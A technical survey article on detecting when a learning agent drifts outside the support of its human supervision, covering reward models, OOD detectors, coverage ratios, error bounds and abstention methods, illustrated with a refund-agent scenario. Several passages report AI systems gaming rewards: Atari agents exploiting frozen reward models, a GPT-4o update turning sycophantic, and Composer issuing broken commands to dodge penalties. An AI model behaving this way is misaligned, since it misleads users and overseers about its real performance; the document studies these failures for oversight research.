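# Detecting when an agent's experience leaves the support of its supervision

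## An agent, its experience and the supervision it was given

Detecting when an agent's experience leaves the support of its supervision is a problem in machine learning for agents that learn both from human judgements on a collection of cases and from their own later experience. The supervision consists of those judgements and the models that engineers train on them. It is a good guide on cases like the ones people judged. But an agent that keeps learning changes its behaviour, and so changes which cases it meets. In time it may reach cases that could never have turned up during labelling, and these lie outside the support of the supervision. The models still produce scores for these cases, and the scores look like any others, so there may be no visible failure. Researchers therefore look for a measurable sign that the agent has left the support, and for a sensible way to respond.

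### States, actions and reward

In this literature, an agent is a program that acts repeatedly in an environment. At each time step it receives information about its situation, called the state, and takes an action. The rule that picks the action is its policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from everything the agent has seen and done so far to a probability distribution over its next action. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions, from the start of a run to its end. In reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a number, the reward, at each step, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total or average reward.

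Unlike an image classifier, whose inputs come from outside, an agent helps determine its next state through its actions. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite for detectors, gives this as the reason that methods for detecting unusual images do not carry over directly to agents. If training changes the policy, the agent's future inputs change too, even if the world otherwise stays the same.

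The question matters more as developers rely more on experience. The reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton described a shift from systems that learn only from human data to systems that learn from their own interactions, in a talk that the Canadian institute Amii published as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). Such systems often still rely on human data to keep their learning on course.

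### Three kinds of supervision

A video game's score can serve as the reward, but most useful tasks have no such score, so people have to supply the guidance.

People can do the task themselves and let the agent copy them. The records of what they did are called demonstrations, and ordinary supervised learning fits the policy to them. Testing the policy on held-out demonstrations measures how often it picks the person's action in the kinds of state the person visited. The test doesn't cover other states, which the policy can reach through small errors. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, add that later reinforcement learning can introduce catastrophic behaviour even when the copied policy was safe at first.

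Judging is often easier than doing, so a second method asks people only to compare. An annotator sees two pieces of behaviour, A and B, and marks the better one. Engineers then train a reward model, a network that assigns a number to behaviour, to predict these preference labels. If R(A) is the total reward that the model gives to A, the usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

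When the two totals are equal, the probability is one half, and when A's total is higher by 1, it is about 0.73. Training adjusts the model's numbers until these probabilities fit the labels, and the agent then learns with the model's output as its reward. A good fit on held-out labels means that the model ranks new pairs well if they come from the same source as the training pairs. The model also returns numbers for pairs from other sources, but the fit doesn't show whether it ranks those pairs well.

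The third kind is the labelled constraint, where people mark what the agent must not do. Saunders and colleagues had a person watch an agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours and block every action that would have led to what they had defined as a catastrophe. They trained a classifier on those decisions, set it to block too much rather than too little, and let it take over from the person. It stopped every catastrophe in two games where the forbidden outcome was simple. In a third game, an early version failed late in training, after the agent's behaviour had shifted.

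Developers of language models combine all three. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues trained one model on judgements of helpfulness for the reward and a separate "cost model" on judgements of harm for the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model that has already learned from demonstrations and adds an explicit guarantee to the constraint. Its algorithm measures the average cost of the finished model's responses on held-out data and adds a margin for sampling error. If the result is above the permitted limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The chance that it returns a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, which the user chooses. In 30 trials on a small model with δ set to 0.1, the algorithm produced no unsafe result.

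This guarantee is about as strong as this kind of supervision can provide, but it depends on several conditions. Chittepu and colleagues say that it assumes the same distribution of prompts in deployment as in training, and that it can weaken if users rephrase their requests or harmful prompts become more common. The guarantee also applies to the average output of the cost model, so any errors that model makes in judging harm carry over into the guarantee.

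### The frozen reward model

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) showed what can happen when an agent keeps learning after the labels stop. The researchers trained agents on nine Atari games while hiding the score from them. The agents first copied an expert's demonstrations, then learned from a reward model trained on preferences between clips of 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds of play. The full schedule used 6,800 labels, 500 at the start and the rest spread over training. In most runs, a program that could read the true score gave the labels instead of a human, which let the researchers run many trials and check the learned reward against the real one.

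Normally the agent and the reward model learn together. The agent plays, the annotator labels clips of that play, the reward model trains on the new labels, and the cycle repeats. To test the finished reward models, Ibarz and colleagues froze those from successful runs and trained new agents against them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, even though they started with a reward model already trained on all the labels. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The return predicted by the reward model kept rising during training while the actual game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues reprinted the curves the same year as their example of an agent gaming its reward model.

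The supply of labels had changed. In the side-by-side procedure, an agent that found a loophole would soon use it often, clips of it would reach the annotator, and the next update would correct the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the feedback was frozen. The natural reading is that the new agents learned to play in ways the old labels did not cover. The curves alone cannot settle this, because a reward model may also be wrong about screens that are common in its training data, and an agent seeking reward will find those errors too. A detector that works by looking for unfamiliar inputs could miss them.

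Constantly labelling new data is a remedy, but it is expensive and requires somebody to know when and where to label. Leike and colleagues wrote that they knew of no principled solution to the shift in distribution, and suggested two stopgaps. One is to detect inputs that are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning drawn from a different distribution than the reference data, so that the agent can defer to a human operator. The other is to widen the training data until it covers every relevant case. They also proposed that an agent defer, or act more cautiously, when its reward model is very uncertain, but they judged the uncertainty estimates available in 2018 too poor for this to work reliably.

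### A refund agent

The problem is easy to see in games because they have a true score to check against. Suppose instead that an online shop uses an agent to handle refund claims, where no such score exists. The state contains the amount, the product, the customer's order history and the conversation so far. The agent can pay, refuse, ask for evidence or pass the claim to a supervisor. A trajectory runs from the customer's first message to the closing of the claim.

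Before launch, the shop's supervisors labelled 10,000 decisions as right or wrong. All of them concerned claims below $200, because the shop sold nothing more expensive. A model trained on these labels agrees with the supervisors on 97% of new claims of that size. After launch, the agent keeps learning from customer ratings, and training penalizes any decision the label model scores as wrong.

Then the shop starts to sell laptops and receives a $900 claim with one blurred photograph. Apart from the amount, it resembles the claims for $40 kettles that supervisors readily refunded on similar evidence, so the label model approves the payment. A supervisor would have asked for the serial number, but no supervisor ever labelled such a claim, and the figure of 97 in 100 does not cover it. The ratings are no substitute for a supervisor's label, because customers who receive $900 tend to be pleased.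 Training therefore makes the policy more likely to pay, and if customers tell others, more large claims follow. Although the first laptop claims came from a change in the shop's stock, some of the later ones result from the agent's own behaviour.

Parts of this story have happened. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Offline tests generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users, but a few expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update and began to withdraw it within days.

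*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor trains its agent Composer on live users' responses and can ship a new version as often as every five hours. The system at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided the bad reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, until monitoring caught the drop in editing. These were faults in the reward rule more than gaps in labelled data, and OpenAI's case is a mix of the two. Both cases still show how fast a policy can change when users' reactions drive it, and that good results on the usual tests may not reveal the change.

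### Alarms, errors and delay

A detector gives each case, or each step of a trajectory, an OOD score, which is higher when the case looks less like the reference data. The operator chooses a threshold, usually from scores on data known to be normal, and any score at or above that threshold raises an alarm. An alarm on a normal case is called a false alarm, and an abnormal case that raises no alarm is called a missed case.

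Suppose a detector gives five refund claims below $200 scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and four laptop claims scores of 5, 7, 8 and 9. A threshold of 4.5 catches all the laptops but raises one false alarm. A threshold of 6.5 removes the false alarm but misses one laptop. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the chance that a random abnormal case scores above a random normal one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Here the laptop claim scores higher in 19 of the 20 possible pairs of a laptop claim and a small claim, so the AUROC is 0.95.

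A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 may still raise many false alarms in use. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.958. With its threshold set to catch 95% of abnormal steps, it also flagged 12.8% of normal ones. If those rates held at the refund desk, on a day with 990 small claims and 10 laptops, the supervisors would receive about 127 false alarms along with nine or ten real ones.

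Detection delay, which AUROC does not measure, is the number of steps between the start of a shift and the first alarm. If laptop claims begin with claim 4,001 and the first alarm comes at claim 4,061, the delay is 60 claims. In the *OOD-RL-Bench* tests on a simulated moon lander, the detector with the best AUROC (0.874) predicted each next state and scored the prediction error. It was also the slowest of the eight detectors, with an average delay of about 272 steps out of a possible 334, counting runs with no alarm as 334. Its threshold was the highest score seen on held-back normal data, and many abnormal scores stayed below that. A detector built on summary statistics of recent steps had a slightly lower AUROC (0.839) and an average delay of 49 steps.

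Both sets of tests hold the policy fixed and inject a fault, such as a noisy sensor or a stuck engine, at a known step. The refund agent's drift has no clear starting step, so the delay in detecting it is harder to define.

An alarm can trigger deferral or halting. Deferral hands the decision to a human or another system, so a supervisor decides the $900 claim. Halting stops updates to the agent, or ends the trajectory, because the training signal can no longer be trusted. A false alarm that leads to deferral takes a few minutes of a supervisor's time, while one that halts learning also discards good experience. If the detector misses the laptop claim, the mistake may cost the shop $900, and if the customer's five-star rating goes into the next update, the agent becomes slightly more likely to pay the next claim.

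## What it means to leave the support

The support consists of all the cases that the labelling process could have produced, and the labelled cases are only a sample of them. The refund agent's supervisors labelled 10,000 decisions, and a $137 claim for a toaster may not be among them. It is still inside the support, because the shop sold toasters at the time and a supervisor could have received such a claim. A $900 laptop claim is outside the support because the shop did not sell laptops then.

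When cases come from a countable list, the support is the set of cases with positive probability. This definition fails for continuous quantities, because each exact value has probability zero. Mathematicians instead put a point in the support if every interval around it, however narrow, has positive probability. In several dimensions, balls replace intervals.

This definition depends only on whether a case was possible. A kind of claim that turns up once in a million lies inside the support, though 10,000 labels would almost certainly contain no example of it. A sample also cannot prove that a kind of claim lies outside the support. If 10,000 independent draws contain no example, this shows only, with 95% confidence, that such claims make up less than about 0.03% of what the process produces. Engineers therefore use stricter substitutes for this definition.

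### Substitutes used in practice

One substitute for the support is the set of regions where the data's density, or probability per unit of length or volume, is high. Under the usual rule, described in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020), a case counts as normal if its density exceeds a threshold. The threshold is often set so that the normal region holds 95% of the probability, which leaves 5% of ordinary cases outside it.

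A worse problem is that density depends on how one records the case. If claims near $10 are four times as dense, per dollar, as claims near $160, a rising threshold rejects the $160 claim first. Recording the logarithm of the amount instead multiplies each density by the amount, so the comparison becomes 4 × 10 against 1 × 160. The $160 claim is now four times as dense, and the threshold rejects the $10 claim first, although the claims have not changed. Le Lan and Dinh show that an invertible change of this kind can give each point any density, so even a perfect estimate of the density is not enough to determine which cases are abnormal.

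A density ratio avoids this difficulty, because a change of units multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, write d(s, a) for the share of its time that a policy spends in state s taking action a, and ρ(s, a) for the share of the recorded data with that state and action. The condition is

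d(s, a) / ρ(s, a) ≤ C for every s and a,

where C is some finite number. If 2% of the labelled decisions are payments of $150 to $200, and such payments now make up 20% of the agent's decisions, the ratio there is 10. If the data contain no such decisions at all, the ratio is infinite, however rarely the agent makes them. In large or continuous state spaces, the ratio can grow so big that guarantees based on it mean nothing.

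The ratio refers to a particular policy. Data have full coverage if the ratio is bounded for every possible policy, which requires records of someone trying nearly everything. Partial coverage requires a bounded ratio for only one good policy. Uehara and Sun prove that an algorithm can then learn a policy about as good as any that the data cover, provided the models it considers include the true environment. Monitoring needs labels that cover the policy the agent follows now. Labels that covered the refund agent at launch may not cover it after a month of updates, an effect known as policy-induced shift.

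Where data are scarce, engineers may define support by counting how often each action was taken. Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, trained a policy on the records of 78 children on ECMO, a machine that supports a failing heart or lungs. They grouped similar patient states into clusters. An action, such as raising the oxygen flow, counted as supported only if clinicians had chosen it at least 5, 10 or 15 times in that cluster. The policy may favour the supported action with the best estimated outcome, but it must choose unsupported actions as often as clinicians did. This restriction cut disagreement with the clinicians by 71% compared with the same method without it. Both the clusters and the minimum count are judgement calls. Broader clusters pool patients who resemble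 each other less, so more actions reach the minimum.

### Labels, training data, competence and changed rules

The phrase "out of distribution" is ambiguous unless the distribution is specified. The laptop claim is outside the labelled data, because no supervisor ever judged such a claim for this shop, but it may well be inside the model's training data as a whole. If the refund agent runs on a language model, that model was probably trained on text about laptop scams, serial numbers and consumer law. A detector that compares the claim with all of that training data would not flag it, while one that compares it with the 10,000 labels should. The training text helps the model describe the claim, but does not establish what the supervisors want done about it.

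Competence is a separate matter. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its answer is correct:

scope of f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where f is the model and Ω gives the true answer. The label model may be right about a $210 coffee machine, just outside the support, and it is wrong about 3 in 100 claims inside it. Two models trained on the same labels share a support but usually differ in scope.

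Aviation engineers also specify an operating domain, the conditions they designed the system for, and this may not match the training data either. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) found that only about 64% of 12,212 training images for a runway detector met the operating conditions they had specified.

A case can also be familiar while its correct answer is new. Suppose the shop shortens its return window from 60 days to 30. Claims made after 45 days still look just like the labelled ones, but the old labels are now wrong. Statisticians write p(x) for the distribution of cases and p(y|x) for the distribution of correct labels given the case. The shorter return window is an example of concept shift, in which only p(y|x) changes, as opposed to covariate shift, in which only p(x) does. *Out-of-Distribution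 Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.

No monitor that sees only the cases can detect a pure concept shift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) proves this by noting that any such monitor computes its score from the cases, so the distribution of the score cannot change unless the distribution of the cases does. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports a test of a detector attached to a model that makes predictions from tables. After the experimenters rewrote the labelling rule, the model's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine of ten datasets the detector's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift.

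It is unclear what a changed rule would mean outside the support. The old process produced no laptop claims, so it defines no p(y|x) for them to compare the new rule with. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when supports do not match, and proposes a replacement. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) defines covariate shift as requiring new cases to stay within the old support. By that definition the laptop claims are not a covariate shift, although many writers use the term more loosely.

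### Hard cases

Suppose all the labelled claims were for items under $80 or between $120 and $200, and a claim for $100 arrives. Strictly, it is outside the support. If the supervisors applied one simple rule on both sides of the gap, the label model will very likely get the claim right, and an alarm would waste a supervisor's time. But the labels cannot show that the rule is equally simple inside the gap. If supervisors paid claims below $80 without a receipt and asked for one above $120, the requirement starts somewhere in between, and the model has placed that threshold without any labels from the gap.

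One could fill such gaps by counting a case as inside if it lies in the convex hull of the data, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the labelled points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show why this fails for inputs with many dimensions. If points are drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, with d large, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d earlier points. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion. They also tested real images, using 30 of the features computed by a trained image network. About 14% of test images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fell inside the hull of the training images, compared with about 0% for CIFAR and 1% for ImageNet, which are sets of photographs.

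Networks classify such test images well. The images also come from the same source as the training images, so they are inside the support by definition. A monitor based on the hull would reject nearly every ordinary photograph, and it would accept the $100 claim whether or not it should.

The literal definition of support excludes too little for language models. If annotators judged replies sampled from a language model, every string is in the support, because the model's last step gives every token a positive probability. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *The Invisible Leash* when asking whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new questions. They count a question as accessible if the model's chance of answering correctly exceeds a small number ε. In experiments, they check whether at least one of n sampled answers is correct. If each sample succeeds with probability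 s, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)^n. With s = 0.001, this is 23% for 256 samples and 98% for 4,096, so the measured support depends on how many answers are sampled.

*Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar threshold to single sequences. Applying a threshold this way requires care because any particular reply of several hundred tokens is extremely improbable, even an ordinary one. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up the probabilities of all correct answers to a question.

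Training might raise the frequency of some kind of reply from one in a billion to one in ten. The literal support stays the same, but annotators who judged a few thousand replies before training will have seen none of this kind. The density ratio does reflect the change, because it is 100 million for these replies.

A case may also be new only as a combination. Suppose twenty accounts each claim $40 for a kettle in the same week, and all give the same delivery address. Each claim resembles hundreds that the supervisors approved, so a coverage test that checks one state and one action at a time would not flag any of them. Such a test is adequate if the state includes everything relevant to the decision, but here it includes only one customer's history, and the fraud involves twenty accounts. If the test compared whole histories instead, nearly every case would be new, because four possible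 actions allow about 1.1 trillion sequences of twenty decisions. Someone therefore has to decide how much of the past to include in a case before testing whether it is in the support. Small departures from the support can also compound along a trajectory.

### Novelty or error

If a model can so easily be wrong inside the support and right outside it, a monitor might do better to look for errors directly. Guérin and colleagues argue for this by testing what a perfect novelty detector would achieve. They took three image datasets as normal and paired each with nine sets of abnormal images. Some showed new classes of object, some had altered brightness, blur or resolution, and some carried small changes designed to fool a network. Because they knew which images were abnormal, they could simulate a detector that separates the two groups perfectly and count how many of two networks' errors it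 would catch.

A perfect novelty detector caught a median of less than 93% of the networks' errors when the abnormal images showed new classes of object. The errors it missed were on normal images, which a novelty detector is designed to accept. It caught a smaller share with other kinds of abnormal image, and it also rejected many of those images that the networks had classified correctly. It is often unclear what should count as abnormal. For example, a network still classified 80% of images correctly after one moderate change of brightness.

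This proposal is hard to apply because nobody can observe an error without a label. At the refund desk, the label model's mistake on a claim is found only when a supervisor checks that claim. Dario and colleagues, who include Guérin, accept that the definition of model scope is "purely theoretical" for this reason. Labelled test data can still help engineers choose between monitors before launch, which is Guérin and colleagues' main recommendation. The choice remains good as long as the errors after launch resemble those in the test.

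Once the cases shift, the error rate cannot be determined from the inputs alone, as Garg and colleagues prove in general. Suppose half of the labelled claims had a blurred photograph and half a clear one, and that 60% of the blurred claims and 20% of the clear ones deserved refusal. A model that refuses every blurred claim and pays every clear one is wrong 30% of the time. Later, 60% of claims are blurred. If each kind still deserves refusal as often as before, which is covariate shift, the error rises to 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 32%. If instead fraud has become more common, while honest and dishonest claims are each blurred as often as before, then 64% of claims now deserve refusal and the error falls to 28%. Because 60% of claims are blurred in both cases, the photographs alone cannot show whether the model has become better or worse.

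An assumption about the shift, or a set of new labels, can make it possible to assess how reliable a model's predictions are on shifted data. Garg and colleagues rely on an assumption. Their method estimates accuracy from the model's confidence, and across many image and text datasets its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, calculate how many new labels are needed for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels. The number grows with the inverse square of the permitted error in each class's cut-off, so halving that error takes four times as many labels.

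Others look for signs of error inside the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction when the internal features the model normally relies on are absent. This may catch some confident mistakes on ordinary-looking images, but a model can be wrong even when all the usual features are active, and a change in what counts as correct would not affect those features. Guérin's group seems right that error is what matters, but monitoring support remains attractive because it can run on every case without waiting for a supervisor.

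### The argument for monitoring support

The hope is that a monitor will limit how long, and how badly, faulty supervision can mislead a learning agent. This rests on four premises:

1. The supervision is reliable on its support.
2. The available data are enough to detect departures from the support.
3. Detection comes in time.
4. The response to an alarm is itself safe.

The premise of reliability on the support fails if the supervisors were wrong, or if the average error is low but the errors are concentrated in one kind of case. The label model's 3% of errors might be scattered, or they might all concern claims without a receipt. If they all concern such claims, the agent could exploit them without leaving the support, which is also one possible explanation for the failures with frozen reward models in Atari. A changed rule, such as the shorter return window, also breaks the premise without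 any departure from the support to detect.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that learning to detect abnormal cases from normal data alone can be impossible, even when normal and abnormal cases never overlap, because too many different boundaries fit any finite sample. Learning becomes possible if a known minimum distance separates the two groups, or if they do not overlap and the density of one of them varies smoothly enough.

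A detector may also lack the information required to recognise an unfamiliar input. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A standard score based on the network's features reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs.

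It is hard to know how often this premise fails. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that normal data give a detector's false-alarm rate, but nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the intended scope, so the share of departures the detector catches is unknown. One can estimate that share only for departures one can name in advance. If half of all out-of-scope uses of a driving system come from leaving Germany, and a location check catches 99% of those, it catches 49.5% of the total.

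How quickly a detector must raise the alarm depends on how fast harm occurs. At the refund desk, one missed step may be enough to cause harm. In the moon-lander tests, the detector with the best AUROC was also the slowest. Slow drift may never trigger the alarm if engineers keep refreshing the reference data with the agent's recent experience, because the reference then moves along with the agent.

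A response to leaving the support can fail in the cases that call for it. In the ECMO study, the policy falls back on the clinicians' own frequencies when too few examples support an action, but in a cluster with only two recorded decisions, those frequencies are based on just those two. If the agent passes the first laptop claim to a supervisor, the supervisor has never handled one either. Halting updates leaves the current policy in place, so an agent that has already learned to pay large claims will go on paying them.

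## Error bounds that carry over to new data, and when to reject it

If the labels on new cases are related to the old ones, the inputs alone can bound a model's error rate on the new cases, though they can't determine it. Domain adaptation theory provides such bounds for a model that learns from labelled cases in one distribution, the source, and is then applied to another, the target, where only the inputs are available. At the refund desk, the source is the process that produced the 10,000 labelled decisions, and the target is the stream of decisions the agent makes now.

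### A bound on the target error

The standard bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let H be the set of all rules that a given kind of model can represent. For every rule h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target cases that h gets wrong. The middle term, half the HΔH-divergence, depends only on the inputs. Any two rules in H disagree on some share of source cases and some share of target cases, and the term is the largest gap between those two shares over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest total of source and target error that any single rule in H achieves.

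The proof compares h with h*, the rule with that lowest total. On target cases, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on target cases is at most their disagreement rate on source cases plus the middle term. On source cases, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these pieces gives the bound.

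Suppose that 70% of the new claims follow the old pattern and 30% are for laptops. Two rules that agree on every small claim and disagree on every laptop claim have a disagreement rate of 0 on the old claims and 0.30 on the new ones. No pair can have a larger gap, so the middle term is 0.30. If the model is wrong on 5% of source cases and λ is 0.02, the bound is

0.05 + 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.37.

A model that is wrong about every laptop would have an error of 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.30 = 33.5%, close to the limit. The bound would be the same for a model that is right about every laptop, though its error would be 3.5%.

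### Estimating the divergence

A simpler measure of distance is the largest difference in probability over all sets of cases. Ben-David and colleagues rejected it because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because it includes differences that wouldn't affect any rule in H. The divergence avoids both problems by using only sets of cases on which two rules in H disagree.

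To estimate the divergence, engineers train a classifier to separate old inputs from new ones, which requires no judgement about which decisions were right. Half the divergence is 1 minus the sum of the classifier's error rates on old and new inputs. In the laptop example, the best such classifier calls laptop claims new and all others old. It mislabels none of the old claims and 70% of the new ones, so half the divergence is 1 − (0 + 0.70) = 0.30. If the classifier could do no better than guess, its error rates would add up to 1 and the divergence would be 0.

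This estimate has two weaknesses. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable in general, even among linear ones, and a worse classifier makes the divergence look smaller than it is. The calculated limit on the error can then be too low. There is also a margin for sampling error,

4 √((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m),

where m is the number of unlabelled cases from each distribution, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and d is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of cases that rules in H can label in every possible way. Ben-David and colleagues illustrated their theory with models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. With their d of 1,601 and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per type of product, the margin comes to 9 or 10, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

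They acknowledged that they had far too little data for meaningful numerical bounds, and used the theory for comparisons instead. The estimated distance between two types of product correlated well with the loss from training on one and testing on the other. An operator could use the divergence in the same way, to rank shifts by how worrying they are, without relying on the number itself.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

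Suppose the inputs stay the same but every correct label flips. The divergence is 0. A rule that is wrong on a share e of source cases is wrong on 1 − e of target cases, so its two error rates sum to 1. This holds for every rule, so λ = 1. A model with a source error of 3% has a target error of 97%. The bound is 0.03 + 0 + 1 = 1.03, which is correct but uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. An operator who assumed that λ was small would expect an error of about 3%.

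The shorter return window is a milder case. Suppose 10% of claims arrive between day 31 and day 60, and supervisors used to pay all of them but would now refuse them all. Any single rule gets each of these claims wrong under either the old labels or the new ones, so λ is at least 0.10, while the divergence is still 0.

Estimating λ requires target labels, because it depends on how well a rule can do on the target. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough target labels would not need to adapt a model from the source. They treated λ as negligible for the reviews, because a single classifier can probably tell praise from complaint well for all products. The equivalent assumption at the refund desk is that the label model could represent a single rule that would satisfy the supervisors on both kettles and laptops. That seems plausible, but only the supervisors can confirm it.

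A common way to reduce the divergence is to give more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, points out that this can increase λ by an arbitrary amount without anyone seeing it. Stavropoulos leaves the old data unweighted and changes the training objective. For every rule f in H, the model should disagree with f on the new inputs no more often than f was wrong on the old labels, apart from a small margin. Engineers can check this condition without target labels, and meeting it removes the model's own source error from the bound. In the laptop example, the bound would fall from 0.37 to about 0.32. The λ term remains, and in the worst case no method can avoid it.

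### Abstaining on single inputs

A bound becomes useful for monitoring when it leads to a decision. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the model abstain on some inputs. Its framework, PQ learning, is named for P, the distribution of labelled cases, and Q, the distribution of new ones. The learner returns a model and a set S of inputs on which the model answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of P that the learner rejects plus the share of Q that it accepts and gets wrong must be at most ε. The learner may reject any amount of Q, because if every new claim is for a laptop, it may have to reject them all.

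Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a model h on the labelled cases.
2. Search H for a rival rule that matches h on every labelled case and differs from it on as many new inputs as possible.
3. If the rival differs on more than a share ε of the new inputs, reject every input on which the two differ, and search again among the rest.
4. Stop when no rival differs on more than ε.

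If the true rule is in H and h fits every label, the true rule is a possible rival. It differs from h wherever h is wrong, so the search cannot stop while h is wrong on accepted inputs that make up more than ε of the new inputs. Rejectron never rejects a labelled case, because every rival agrees with h on those, so it seldom rejects future cases from the same source. Each round removes more than ε of the new inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

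This gives a better answer to the $100 claim, which fell in a gap between the labelled amounts. Suppose each rule in H requires a receipt above some amount. If the cut-off lies in the gap, rival rules disagree about $100 claims, and Rejectron rejects these claims if they are common enough. If supervisors never asked for a receipt at any labelled amount, every remaining rule agrees about $100 claims and Rejectron accepts them, though the rules still disagree about $900 claims. But if the model ignores the amount, no rival rule can treat laptops differently because of their price, and Rejectron may accept them.

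The guarantee needs a lot of data. With n labelled cases and n new ones, Rejectron rejects at most ε* of P and is wrong on at most 2ε* of Q, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, these limits are about 9% and 19% for a rule with a single cut-off (d = 1), and about 29% and 57% for d = 10. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that the dependence on √(d/n) is unavoidable in general, so halving the error takes about four times as many cases, compared with about twice as many without a shift.

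Imperfect rules make the problem harder. If all that is known is that some rule in H has an error of at most 2% on both distributions, no method can guarantee that both the rejection rate on P and the error on Q are below 5%. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the sharpest known form of this trade-off. They split λ into its source part and its target part. If the learner may reject a share η of P, its error on accepted new cases is at most

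λ_target + (λ_source + lowest source error) / η + ε.

If we set each of the three error terms to 0.01 and leave out ε, the limit is 0.41 at η = 5% and 0.11 at η = 20%. Small errors in fitting the old labels therefore raise the limit much more when the operator wants few rejections.

Rejectron has to see the new inputs before it decides what to reject, because inputs that look normal individually can be suspicious in large numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrated this with images of handwritten letters. Half of one test set consisted of ordinary letters, and the other half of thousands of near-copies of a few letters that a classifier had got wrong. SelectiveNet, an earlier method that fixes its rejection rule in advance, had an error rate of 76.8% in this test, compared with 0.8% in a test with added capital letters. A simplified version of their method, which trains a classifier to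 separate old images from new ones, had low error and rejected few ordinary letters in both tests. An agent that keeps exploiting a flaw in its reward model produces data similar to the near-copies.

### Rejecting a whole sample

Another approach gives one verdict on the whole sample. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define an algorithm that receives labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs. It either rejects the sample or accepts it and returns a model. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

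- **Soundness:** if the algorithm accepts, the model's target error is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the algorithm accepts.

Without completeness, an algorithm could meet the definition by rejecting everything. The definition assumes nothing about the target inputs. The error limit is ε when one rule in H fits both the old and the new labels perfectly. Otherwise it is a constant multiple of λ, plus ε, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can remove the dependence on λ. Completeness requires the algorithm to accept when the inputs have not changed, even if every label has flipped.

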